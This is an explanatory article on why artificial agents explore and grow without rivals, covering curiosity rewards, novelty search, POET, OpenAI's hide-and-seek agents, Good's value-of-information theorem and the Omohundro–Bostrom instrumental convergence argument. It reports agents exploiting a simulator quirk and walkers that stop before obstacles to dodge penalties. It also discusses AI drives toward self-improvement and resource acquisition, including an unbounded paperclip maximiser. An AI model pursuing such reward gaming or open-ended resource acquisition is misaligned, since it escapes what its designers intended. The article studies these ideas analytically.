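# Non-competitive motives for exploration and growth in artificial agents

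## What counts as a motive in an artificial agent

An artificial agent is a computer program, or a robot controlled by one, that takes in observations and chooses actions. Some agents explore new places, learn skills that no task requires and extend their control over their surroundings, even when they have no rival. Researchers have proposed several motives that could produce this behaviour: the usefulness of knowledge and resources for other goals, curiosity about what the agent cannot yet predict, learning progress (a reward for getting better), empowerment (a reward for having control over what happens next) and efficiency.

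Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. without giving it the score or a signal that a life had ended. Its only reward came from a network that tried to predict the next screen, and the reward was higher when the prediction was worse. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, had already tested the idea on a smaller scale in Mario and the shooting game VizDoom.

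It is tempting to say that the agent wanted to see the next level. Pinning down what that could mean takes some vocabulary.

### Agents, rewards and world models

In the Mario case, the agent is the program that presses the buttons, and the environment is the game, meaning everything that responds to the buttons. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into a choice of action, usually as a set of probabilities. For example, on a given screen the policy might be to jump with probability 0.7 and run right with probability 0.3. A reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the experiments on this subject, an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward over time. It usually gives distant rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between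 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value.

Nothing in the algorithm depends on where the number comes from. A game score works, and so does a prediction error.

A world model is a learned predictor: given the current observation and an action, it estimates the next observation. It supplies predictions and no preference among them, so it is not a motive in itself. Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, put agents into Game Boy games with seven buttons and no reward from the game. In one of their set-ups the agent queried a world model for the screen that each button would produce, then pressed the button whose predicted screen looked closest to completing a written task. The preference came from the task. (The predictions weren't much help either: the agent did worse with the world model than without it.)

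### Entropy and mutual information

Several of the motives have definitions in bits, and these rest on two quantities. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is on average:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Suppose a closed door has either a corridor or a cupboard behind it. If the agent gives each a probability of one half, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives the corridor 0.9 and the cupboard 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. The entropy is zero once the agent is certain.

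Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X once Y is known. Suppose a robot pushes or pulls a door, each half the time, and the door opens at every push and never at a pull. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the door opens if the action is unknown and none if it is known, so the mutual information between action and result is 1 bit. If the hinge sticks so that a push works only half the time, the door opens in a quarter of all attempts, and the entropy of the result is 0.81 bits. A push leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and a pull leaves none, an average of 0.5 bits, so the mutual information drops to 0.31 bits. If the door runs on a random timer regardless of what the robot does, the mutual information is zero.

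Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, use information measures to sort a large part of the field into methods that reward surprise, novelty or skill learning. They add that an intrinsic motive need not involve an information measure, and some of the examples below don't.

### Three ways to have a motive

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a door it has never opened, and opens it.

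A robot's motive for opening a door may be part of its objective, a means to another goal, or a trained disposition. In the first case, its engineers wrote a reward for camera images unlike any in its memory, and the room behind the door supplies some. In the second, the robot has a parcel for room 14, which is missing from its map, and its planner estimates that the way there probably leads through this door. In the third, the robot learned to move by imitating recordings of people walking through buildings, and it opens doors because those people did, without a reward for opening doors or a plan that requires it.

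A single trial cannot distinguish these explanations, so the evidence has to come from changing the robot's situation or training and observing how its behaviour changes. If door-opening served the delivery, it should stop once the robot has a complete map. If it came from a reward for unfamiliar images, that reward will shrink to almost nothing after the robot has looked into the same room a hundred times, and a robot that is still learning should open that door less often. If it is a habit copied from recordings, it should persist through both changes but weaken if the engineers retrain the robot on recordings in which the doors stay shut. A motive in the objective can also be checked by reading the code for the corresponding term.

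In practice the categories overlap. A robot that found its parcels behind doors through a million training episodes may keep opening doors after the parcel has arrived, so that a means has become a disposition. Something similar happens to a motive in the objective once training ends, when nothing computes a reward any more but the policy still opens doors.

The Mario agent had a real motive of the second kind. It avoided dying, although Burda and colleagues had removed every signal that would make death bad. Their explanation is that death sent the agent back to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well, so it made fewer prediction errors there. Survival was an instrumental goal, rewarded only through the prediction errors that came later. By the same reasoning, an agent of this design would deliberately walk into a pit if the pit led somewhere new.

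Psychologists faced the same problem with animals when they asked whether exploration was only a learned way to get food and safety. Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe one test in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. If an animal values a signal only because it predicts food, the signal stops motivating the animal once food no longer follows, but the chance to explore keeps motivating it without being paired with food. The researchers take this as evidence that animals evolved an innate motive to explore.

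They also ran a simulation similar to the example of the robot and its door. An agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in the corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and act at once, because the food escaped a step later. The researchers measured success by how much food an agent ate over its lifetime, but the agent's reward could be based on something else. They tested 54,000 reward functions and kept the one under which learning agents ate the most. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was just opening and −0.05 otherwise. That small difference made agents run back and forth opening empty boxes, so they already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

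During the half of its life when the boxes were empty, the agent could not have learned to open them as a means to food, since it had never eaten. For the researchers, opening boxes was only a means, because their search over reward functions favoured a higher reward for it only when this led to more eating later. The same behaviour can therefore be an end for the agent and a means for whoever chose its reward, so whether it is instrumental depends on whose goals are being considered.

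### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

An extrinsic reward is a reward for success at a task set from outside, such as points in a game or a delivered parcel. An intrinsic reward is one computed from the agent's own learning, predictions or control. The usual way to use both is to add them:

total reward = extrinsic reward + weight × intrinsic reward

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) weights the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards in the sum by λ and 1 − λ, which is equivalent after rescaling as long as the extrinsic weight is not zero. Setting the extrinsic term to zero gives the Mario agent.

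Researchers add the second term because many tasks give rewards too rarely for an agent to learn from them. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the last room and 0 everywhere else. An agent trained on that reward alone never reached the last room in any trial, so it had no reward to learn from. Agents trained with an added curiosity term typically learned to reach it every time.

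In a second simulation by Singh and colleagues, a bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it can perceive only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The extrinsic part of the reward is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The intrinsic part is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took this action from this square. An action it last took one step ago earns 0, and one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9. The best combination Singh and colleagues found gave the extrinsic part a weight of 0.147 and the intrinsic part a weight of 0.989. With these weights, an action last taken ten steps ago earned 0.89, about six times as much as eating a worm.

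| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps (average) |
|---|---|
| Food only | 1.086 |
| None (random actions) | 60.51 |
| Food and neglected actions | 408.70 |

The bird with the food reward alone had exactly the objective its designers cared about, and it ate less than a fiftieth of what a random bird ate. Its world model wrongly placed food where it had found food before, and the bird got stuck. The intrinsic term made up for a defect in the agent, which Singh and colleagues consider a major function of such rewards generally. It follows that the right weight depends on the agent and the world it lives in. Dividing through by 0.147 puts the bird's weight at about 6.7 in the formula above. For a set of Atari games with rare rewards, Burda and colleagues used 0.01, without tuning it, and the bonus improved the score in four games out of five. (The two weights don't compare directly, because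 each depends on the units of the reward it multiplies.)

The word "intrinsic" misleadingly suggests a motive that the agent came up with, but in all of these experiments researchers wrote or selected the formula. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) makes a more useful distinction, in which extrinsic reward comes from the environment and the designer of the learning algorithm has to take it as it is, while intrinsic reward is part of the algorithm. "Intrinsic" describes what goes into the calculation. Of the fourteen works on intrinsic reward that Yu and colleagues classify by source, the reward came from people in eleven and from an AI model in the other three, where people had decided to use the model for that purpose.

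A motivation can arise inside the body without being intrinsic. Aubret and colleagues count hunger as extrinsic because it concerns a need and has nothing to do with what the animal is learning. A robot's reward for a full battery would also be extrinsic.

Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that the two kinds of reward lie on a continuum, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success. Opening boxes, for example, contributes less directly than eating. A reward for opening boxes is also hard to classify under the definition by calculation, because it doesn't measure anything the agent has learned or predicted. The definition works well enough for prediction error, learning progress and empowerment, because their formulas show what they measure.

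### Growth, competition and conflict

An agent explores when it goes where it has not been or tries actions whose results it does not know. It grows when it gains knowledge, skills, resources or control over its surroundings. The random bird explored all its life but never got better at finding worms, because nothing it met could change how it acted. A robot that practises a familiar grip until it stops dropping cups grows with hardly any exploration. Even when an agent tries to learn from what it finds, it may not improve. Ashok and colleagues used curiosity to find unusual stretches of play and had a model write guides from them. Access to the guides improved task completion by 22% on some games and lowered it by 30% in the worst case.

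Competition here means that one agent's reward rises because another's falls. The same game can therefore be competitive or not, depending on its rewards. Pong is competitive when each player earns points from the other's misses. Burda and colleagues ran it with curiosity as the only reward on both sides, and the rallies grew longer until they broke the game emulator. This is weaker evidence about cooperation than it looks, because one partly shared network controlled both paddles, so the two players were not separate agents.

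Conflict is a wider notion than competition. Agents are in conflict when they cannot all get what they pursue, whether or not any of them gains from another's loss. Two robots that explore the same building on nearly empty batteries, with one charging dock between them, are in conflict. Neither gets any reward when the other's battery runs out, but one of them will still run out of power. The Mario agent's reward contained no term for beating anybody, but the agent still defeated the bosses, presumably because they blocked its way to screens it had not seen.

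Which motives other than rivalry can make an artificial agent explore and grow? Do today's language-model agents have any of them? Would an agent with only such motives avoid conflict with others?

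## What competition provides, and growth without it

*Enhanced POET* (2020), a paper on algorithms that invent their own training tasks, points out that once an agent has solved a task, running the learning algorithm for longer gains nothing. Someone then has to design a harder task. If the agent competes against an opponent that also learns, the task gets harder whenever the opponent improves, without anyone having to redesign it.

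### Why an opponent keeps an agent learning

The usual method is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Suppose two copies of a program play a board game, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Both begin with random moves, and each wins half the time. By chance, one copy tries a trap that wins more often than its other moves, and the algorithm makes the trap more likely. The other copy now loses more often. The few replies that escape the trap earn it more reward than the rest, so the algorithm makes those replies more likely, until the trap stops working and each copy again wins half the time. Both copies now play better than they did at the start, and the one that set the trap needs a new strategy to regain its advantage. Researchers call a sequence of tasks that agents create by playing each other in this way an automatic curriculum, or autocurriculum.

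An even match is useful because the algorithm learns from differences between outcomes. The result of a game between equals has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent wins or loses 99% of its games against a fixed opponent, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and nearly every game ends the same way. Playing against a copy that learns at the same pace keeps the match close to even at every level of skill.

Competition doesn't always lead to improvement. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player favours rock, the other has reason to favour paper, the first then does better with scissors, and the second moves to rock. Each change wins games against the current opponent, but neither player ends up any better. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) lists this cycling among the common failures of competitive evolution, in which programs reproduce according to their results against each other. One side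 may also get so far ahead that the other can't learn from its defeats, or both may settle into a mediocre stalemate.

Even a healthy arms race ends early if the game is small. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses draw every game, and more self-play will not make them better. In a larger game, agents can improve for longer, but they still learn only what helps them win. Their opponents change while the rest of the environment stays the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that no amount of training at a fixed contest, such as Go or pushing an enemy off a pedestal, will produce a system that can write poetry or invent mathematics.

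### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019). Two teams of agents, hiders and seekers, played in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders received a reward of 1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move during the first 40% of each game, so the hiders had time to prepare. Agents could drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Agents received no reward for touching objects.

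At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes and walls. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp against a shelter and climb over. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before they hid.

The researchers expected the sequence to end here, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building anything, which was the sixth and last stage the researchers identified. OpenAI admitted in its summary that it had not known the environment supported some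 of these strategies.

Seekers benefited from learning to climb ramps only after the hiders had shelters, and hiders benefited from learning to lock ramps only after the seekers could climb them. Each team's success created the next problem for the other. This progression also depended on variety in the environment. When the researchers varied the rooms and objects less between games, fewer of the six stages appeared.

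Baker and colleagues also tested whether curiosity could produce the same skills by removing the game and rewarding agents in the same world for exploring. They tried count-based exploration, which gives more reward for rarely visited states, and random network distillation, which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. When the count covered only the positions of the boxes, the agents learned to move boxes around, but with no apparent plan. When it covered everything the agents could observe, they did less with the boxes, presumably because turning round or walking a few steps was enough to reach a new state. Random network distillation did not lead to shelters either.

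The researchers concluded that competition produces skills far more relevant to humans and may scale better as environments become more complex. But part of the difference comes from the choice of game rather than from rivalry, because a shelter is valuable in a game about hiding and has no special value to an agent that collects unfamiliar box positions.

Tests on new tasks are fairer, since neither kind of agent had trained for them. Baker and colleagues compared agents trained in hide-and-seek, agents trained with count-based exploration, and untrained agents by letting them all practise five such tasks.

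| Task | What the agent had to do | Did hide-and-seek training do better than both alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes move left or right and say how many went each way | No |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Yes |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order it has to discover | Yes |
| Construction from a blueprint | Move boxes onto marked sites | Yes |
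| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around an object | No |

The researchers reported these results as learning curves, in which agents trained on hide-and-seek did better on three of the five tasks. Their failure at shelter construction is odd, because they had built shelters over millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents carried over useful ways of representing a scene, but that their skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse. If so, the agents had learned to build shelters against seekers, which helped little when there were no seekers.

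### Two curious players in Pong

Baker and colleagues removed both the game and the rivalry, whereas Burda and colleagues had earlier kept the game and removed only the reward for winning. Their curious agent had done well at several Atari games, and they wondered how much of its success depended on the fixed strategies of the built-in opponents. To find out, they had the agent control both paddles in two-player Pong. The same agent won and lost every point, so they measured progress by how long the games lasted instead of by the score.

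The two curious players kept the ball in play instead of trying to win, and their rallies grew long enough to break the emulator. They probably did this for the same reason the curious Mario agent avoided dying. A missed ball leads to a familiar restart, while a long rally keeps leading to positions the agent has seen less often. A player that wants to win would treat each extra exchange as a failed attempt to score, but when both players are curious, a miss by either one cuts both off from those less familiar positions.

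The agent learned to return the ball without a teacher or a reward for points, which counts as growth. But it had no reason to learn to aim where the other paddle couldn't reach, so this kind of training would probably make a poor competitor.

### Novelty search

The curious Pong agent collected its reward while it played. Another approach leaves the agent's own rewards alone and changes which agents an evolutionary algorithm selects to reproduce. Such an algorithm randomly changes a population of programs, selects some of them, and repeats. Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced novelty search, which selects programs for behaving differently from all the others, and they tested it on simulated robots in mazes in a 2011 paper.

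The conventional way to evolve a maze robot is to select those that finish closest to the goal. If a dead end happens to lie near the goal, robots that get stuck there score well, and their descendants get stuck there too. Novelty search ignores the goal. It gives a robot *x* the score

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* most similar behaviours among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were novel in their time. In the mazes, a robot's behaviour was the place where it finished, and dist was the squared distance between two such places. Take *k* = 3. A robot whose nearest neighbours finished 1, 2 and 2 units away scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A robot whose nearest neighbours finished 10, 20 and 20 units away scores 300. Once many robots have finished in the same dead end, one more scores close to zero there.

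In 39 of 40 runs in the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal. Selection for closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 runs and random selection in 4. In the easier maze, novelty search and selection for closeness always succeeded, but selection for closeness took about three times as many trials. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot, and those from novelty search walked further than those selected by an objective.

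They then removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so robots could drive off into empty space. Novelty search now solved the maze in only 5 runs out of 100, against 2 for selection by closeness. A robot could finish somewhere new by leaving in a slightly different direction, which took no skill. In the closed maze, the walls had made the remaining new places hard to reach.

The selection rule favored novelty, but the robots themselves weren't curious, so the successful ones typically drove straight to the goal. Some rivalry remained, since robots had to outscore others to reproduce and a robot's score fell if others finished near it. But they never met in the maze, so no robot could gain by obstructing another.

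### Minimal-criterion coevolution

A minimal criterion replaces ranking with a basic test. Any candidate that passes may reproduce, and doing better than the test requires gives it no advantage. *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) presents this as an alternative to the conventional abstraction of evolution, which centres on competition for fitness.

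In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved two populations together, one of mazes and one of neural networks that steer through them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. Neither population gains when the other fails, since a maze that no network can solve leaves no descendants. A single run produced a broad range of maze layouts and successful routes, and the mazes became more complex as the networks evolved to solve them.

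Wang and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the algorithm. Once a network has solved a maze, nothing pushes it to solve that maze better. If a new maze is slightly too hard for every current network, the algorithm deletes it at once, even if one could have learned to solve it with practice. Complexity can therefore rise only by drift.

### POET

Wang and colleagues designed POET with these weaknesses in mind. It pairs every environment with an agent that trains in it. The environments are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and the first is flat ground. The agent earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. When it scores at least 200, its course may produce altered copies, for example with a wider gap or a taller stump. A copy joins the population only if the agent it starts with scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too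 hard or too easy. The algorithm gives priority to courses unlike those it already has.

The algorithm also occasionally tests agents on each other's courses. If an agent from another course does better than the current one, a copy of it replaces the current agent. This helps when the current agent has learned a gait that small changes can't improve, because an agent from another course may have learned a different one.

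To test whether POET's process was necessary, Wang and colleagues used the same optimiser to train new agents directly on three courses that POET had created and solved. A solution required a score of 230, but the best of five attempts scored 17.9 on the course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on the course with high stumps. The agents had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling. A curriculum that led directly towards the target course also failed for many of POET's courses.

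The scores show that an agent can get stuck when it practises only the course it is supposed to master, and that practice on other courses can get it past the same obstacles. They don't show that POET would win on courses someone else chose, since the test gave it an advantage by using only courses it had already solved.

The walkers in POET had neither an opponent nor a motive to grow. They were rewarded for covering ground, and the surrounding algorithm supplied new challenges. It could vary only five properties of a course, each with a maximum, such as nine steps for a staircase. *Enhanced POET* lists the limitations of this domain, and the lack of a general measure of open-ended progress, among the reasons the original experiment could not establish POET's potential.

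### What a substitute for competition has to supply

An opponent's latest strategy gives an agent something new to overcome, so an agent without an opponent needs another source of goals. Altered mazes and obstacle courses can provide new goals, as can places where no earlier robot has ended its run. However, the maze without outer walls shows that a supply of new goals may lead to very little skill.

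The goals also need an order of difficulty that the agent can follow. Soros and colleagues found that their simulated world stagnated when the minimal criterion was extremely strict and when they relaxed it completely. It diverged in an orderly way only when the strictness was in between. Wang and colleagues had to choose an intermediate range of difficulty for POET by hand, whereas in self-play an equally matched opponent provides it automatically.

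Finally, the process must have no fixed end point. In their O'Reilly article *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) observe that even evolutionary algorithms designed for diversity soon run out of new things to find in their search space. Competition does not prevent this in a fixed game, since two players who have mastered noughts and crosses have nothing more to learn from playing it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the environment must also keep changing, and ultimately the reward.

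## Exploring and improving as a means to another goal

The walkers in POET improved because the algorithm around them kept supplying harder courses. An agent whose goal has nothing to do with exploration can also have its own reason to explore, as long as what it finds out could help it reach that goal.

### A trial that pays for itself

Suppose an agent chooses between two machines in each of N rounds, and its only goal is to collect as many points as possible. The agent knows that one machine gives 0.6 points every round. The other is untested. With probability 0.4 it gives 1 point every round, and otherwise it never gives any.

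The untested machine is worth 0.4 points a round on average, so an agent that considered only the next round would never touch it. Trying it once costs 0.2 points on average, but one round is enough to reveal which kind of machine it is. If it pays, the agent stays with it and earns 0.4 points more than before in every remaining round. If it doesn't, the agent goes back to the known machine. The trial therefore adds an average of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 points to each of the N − 1 remaining rounds, and it changes the expected total by

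0.16(N − 1) − 0.2 = 0.16N − 0.36

| Rounds | Expected total without the trial | Expected total with the trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.16 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.92 | +0.12 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 7.24 | +1.24 |

With three or more rounds, the agent should explore immediately, since each round of delay gives up another 0.16 points. After the trial, the agent no longer has this motive to explore, and if it keeps using the new machine, it does so only for the points.

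The motive also depends on whether the result could change what the agent does. If the known machine gave 1 point a round, the trial would be a waste no matter how many rounds there were, because even the best result would give the agent no reason to switch.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why somebody betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Good showed that an agent that maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes, never does worse on average by making a free observation before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and traces earlier versions of the idea to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage.

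The proof compares choosing after the observation with choosing before it. Let f(j,k) be the value of act *j* when the observation has result *k*, multiplied by the probability of that result. An agent that observes first can pick the best act for each result, while an agent that doesn't observe has to use one act for all of them. Good's theorem follows from the inequality

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

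The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has seen the result is still free to use the same act every time. Suppose somebody tells the agent in the example, free of charge, whether the untested machine pays. For a single round, the values are:

| Act | Untested machine pays | Untested machine doesn't pay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the known machine | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Use the untested machine | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
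| Use the better one in each case | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

The value of information is 0.76 minus 0.60, or 0.16 points a round. It is zero if one act is at least as good as every other whatever the result. If the agent loses points by observing, it has to subtract them from this value. It lost 0.2 points for the trial.

The theorem has other limits. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that the standard model treats knowledge as useful only for making decisions and assumes that other agents can't see what the agent knows. Robbers have less reason to threaten a guard who can prove that he doesn't know the combination of a safe, so he may be better off not learning it, even for free. The theorem also assumes that the agent has exact probabilities. Some agents may have only a range, such as "between 0.2 and 0.7", and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result doesn't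 hold for them under plausible existing decision theories.

### Learning to explore from reward alone

An agent can act on the value of information without calculating it. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents to maximise reward, with no bonus for exploring. The agents played games like the one with the two machines and moved around simple grids. The researchers expected exploration to emerge if the environment had recurring regularities, the agent had a memory, and the training algorithm could credit an action for rewards that came much later.

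Agents with a memory in a regular environment learned to seek information. Removing either the memory or the regularities made the exploration disappear. With the two machines, for instance, an agent that forgot the result of its trial couldn't use it, and the result wouldn't be worth remembering if the untested machine changed at random every round.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that search for an answer over several attempts. By default, every attempt counts towards the reward, but the researchers can also mark some attempts as exploration and give them a reward of zero. These attempts remain in the agent's context, so exploration is purely a means to doing better later, at least as far as the training signal goes.

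An agent can learn this way only if it sometimes finds a reward. In Burda and colleagues' nine-room maze, the agent without a curiosity bonus never found one. An agent that could reason about rooms it had not yet seen would not have had this problem.

### Planning over beliefs

One trial was enough to learn everything about the untested machine, but a trial usually leaves some doubt. The agent then has to plan several observations ahead and consider what it might believe after each one.

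The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process formalizes this. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions and rewards, with probabilities for what happens next that depend only on the current state and action. The Bayes-adaptive version includes the agent's beliefs in the state. In the two-machine example, the machines never change, but the agent's probability that the untested one pays does. It starts at 0.4, and trying the machine moves it to 1 with probability 0.4 and to 0 with probability 0.6.

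The agent knows these probabilities, so it can plan through its possible beliefs as it would plan a route. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that an agent that only maximises reward in the enlarged problem acts optimally in the original one, given its beliefs. It needs no separate rule for when to explore. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future returns. A delivery robot that planned this way would find out where the corridors lead and ignore the pictures on the walls.

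But the calculation quickly becomes too large. With four actions and two possible results for each, there are eight possible outcomes for the next step and more than a billion for the next ten, and each may leave the agent with different beliefs. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the number of these combined states grows exponentially with the planning horizon. According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), the exact solution is too hard to compute even for tiny problems, partly because each predicted step requires averaging over every model of the world the agent still considers possible.

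The algorithm in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) approximates the optimal policy. It draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs, simulates a future in it, and repeats this many times. Its estimates converge to the optimal policy as the number of samples goes to infinity, and the paper applies it to a problem with infinitely many states. But the agent still has to simulate many futures before it acts.

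*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) splits the value of a situation into a value of opportunity, which is what the agent could expect there if it had learned nothing, and a value of information, which is what its experience adds. Common reinforcement learning algorithms don't account for the value of information by themselves, and the paper gives this as the reason why bonuses for novel observations are popular. A curiosity bonus is then an easily computed substitute for a calculation that is infeasible in practice.

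A bonus for new observations can reward an agent for gathering information that has no value. In the paper's example, an agent that watches television has more information in its history afterwards, but that information has zero value if it can't help the agent earn more reward.

### Why very different goals favour learning and better tools

An agent can also improve itself or its tools. Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips a day and could spend seven days redesigning its process, after which it would make 200 a day. It would make 700 fewer paperclips during the redesign and 100 more each day afterward, so the redesign would increase its total output if it had more than 14 days in all. The 14-day threshold would be the same for a machine that counted grains of sand or calculated decimals of pi, as long as the redesign took a week and doubled its speed.

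Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, built a general argument on this kind of reasoning. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to model and improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For learning, self-improvement and technology, the argument has four premises:

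1. The agent chooses its actions by how much they contribute to its final goal.
2. Better knowledge, algorithms or tools would increase that contribution for most final goals.
3. The agent is able to obtain these improvements and recognises that they would help.
4. The improvements bring in more than they cost over the period the agent cares about.

If all four hold for an agent, it has a reason to grow, whatever its final goal and whether or not it has a rival.

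Omohundro argues that self-improvement is useful mainly because its effects last. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he describes a robot that only plays chess. Making a better move improves one game, but learning faster improves every later game. But a robot that accidentally changed its goal would spend its whole future on the wrong thing, so it also has a reason to study itself before it changes anything.

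Bostrom makes a similar case for technology, which he describes as more efficient ways of turning given inputs into valued outputs. A software agent might look for algorithms that run faster on the same hardware, and an agent that builds things for methods that use less material and energy. He and Omohundro also list self-protection and acquiring resources, which relate more directly to conflict with others.

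### Where the argument stops

Whether the redesign is worthwhile depends on how much time the paperclip machine has left. With ten days left, the machine should skip the redesign and keep making paperclips. If the redesign raised output by only 10%, it would increase total output only if more than 77 days remained. Discounting future rewards has the same effect as a short life. In the two-machine example, an agent with no last round but a discount factor γ should try the untested machine only if γ is above about 0.56. Bostrom lists a high discount rate among the reasons why even an unrivalled superintelligence might not develop some technologies.

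He also gives reasons why an agent might do without intelligence. If it can rely on expert advice, it may have little use for knowledge of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Some final goals rule out growth directly. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible.

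An agent with a modest goal may still have a reason to keep growing. Bostrom considers a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. If it maximises expected utility, it may never finish, because it could keep using extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but even a tiny gain is enough if checking has no downside for the machine and it has nothing better to do. A modest goal therefore limits growth only if growth has a downside that the agent takes into account, or if the agent stops once it is certain enough.

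An agent that stops once it is "certain enough" is no longer a maximiser. For example, an agent might play the two machines for ten rounds and accept any plan that guarantees 5 points. Using the known machine throughout gives it 6 points, and trying the other machine first gives it at least 5.4. Both plans are good enough, so whether it explores depends on which plan it considers first. If it needs 7 points instead, the known machine can't provide them, so it has to try the other one. An agent that doesn't seek the maximum can therefore still have a strong reason to explore when what it knows isn't enough to reach its goal.

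The argument doesn't apply to an agent that runs on habits, because such an agent doesn't choose actions for their contribution to a goal. If it opens doors because the people in its training recordings did, the usefulness of open doors doesn't explain its behavior. It may still learn and explore, but one would have to look at its training to predict that.

Omohundro replies that advanced systems will not stay this way. He appeals to a theorem in economics that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. He argues that a system able to modify itself would find and remove such flaws, even if no competitor was exploiting them yet.

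Bostrom uses much the same framework but is more cautious. He thinks an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker has little to lose from somewhat incoherent beliefs, and may save effort by keeping them. His objection seems right, because repairing a flaw takes effort that the benefit may not justify. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists the messiness of human motivation among four possible weak points of the theory. People are intelligent, yet it is far from obvious that they have a fixed final goal to which everything else is a means.

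The argument is therefore most convincing for an agent that plans far ahead, has a goal that it can always achieve more fully, and can change itself using few resources. It doesn't establish that any particular system is such an agent.

### What happens if exploration never stops

An agent that explores only when it expects a benefit may stop too early. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives no reward until some unknown time and a reward of 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes.

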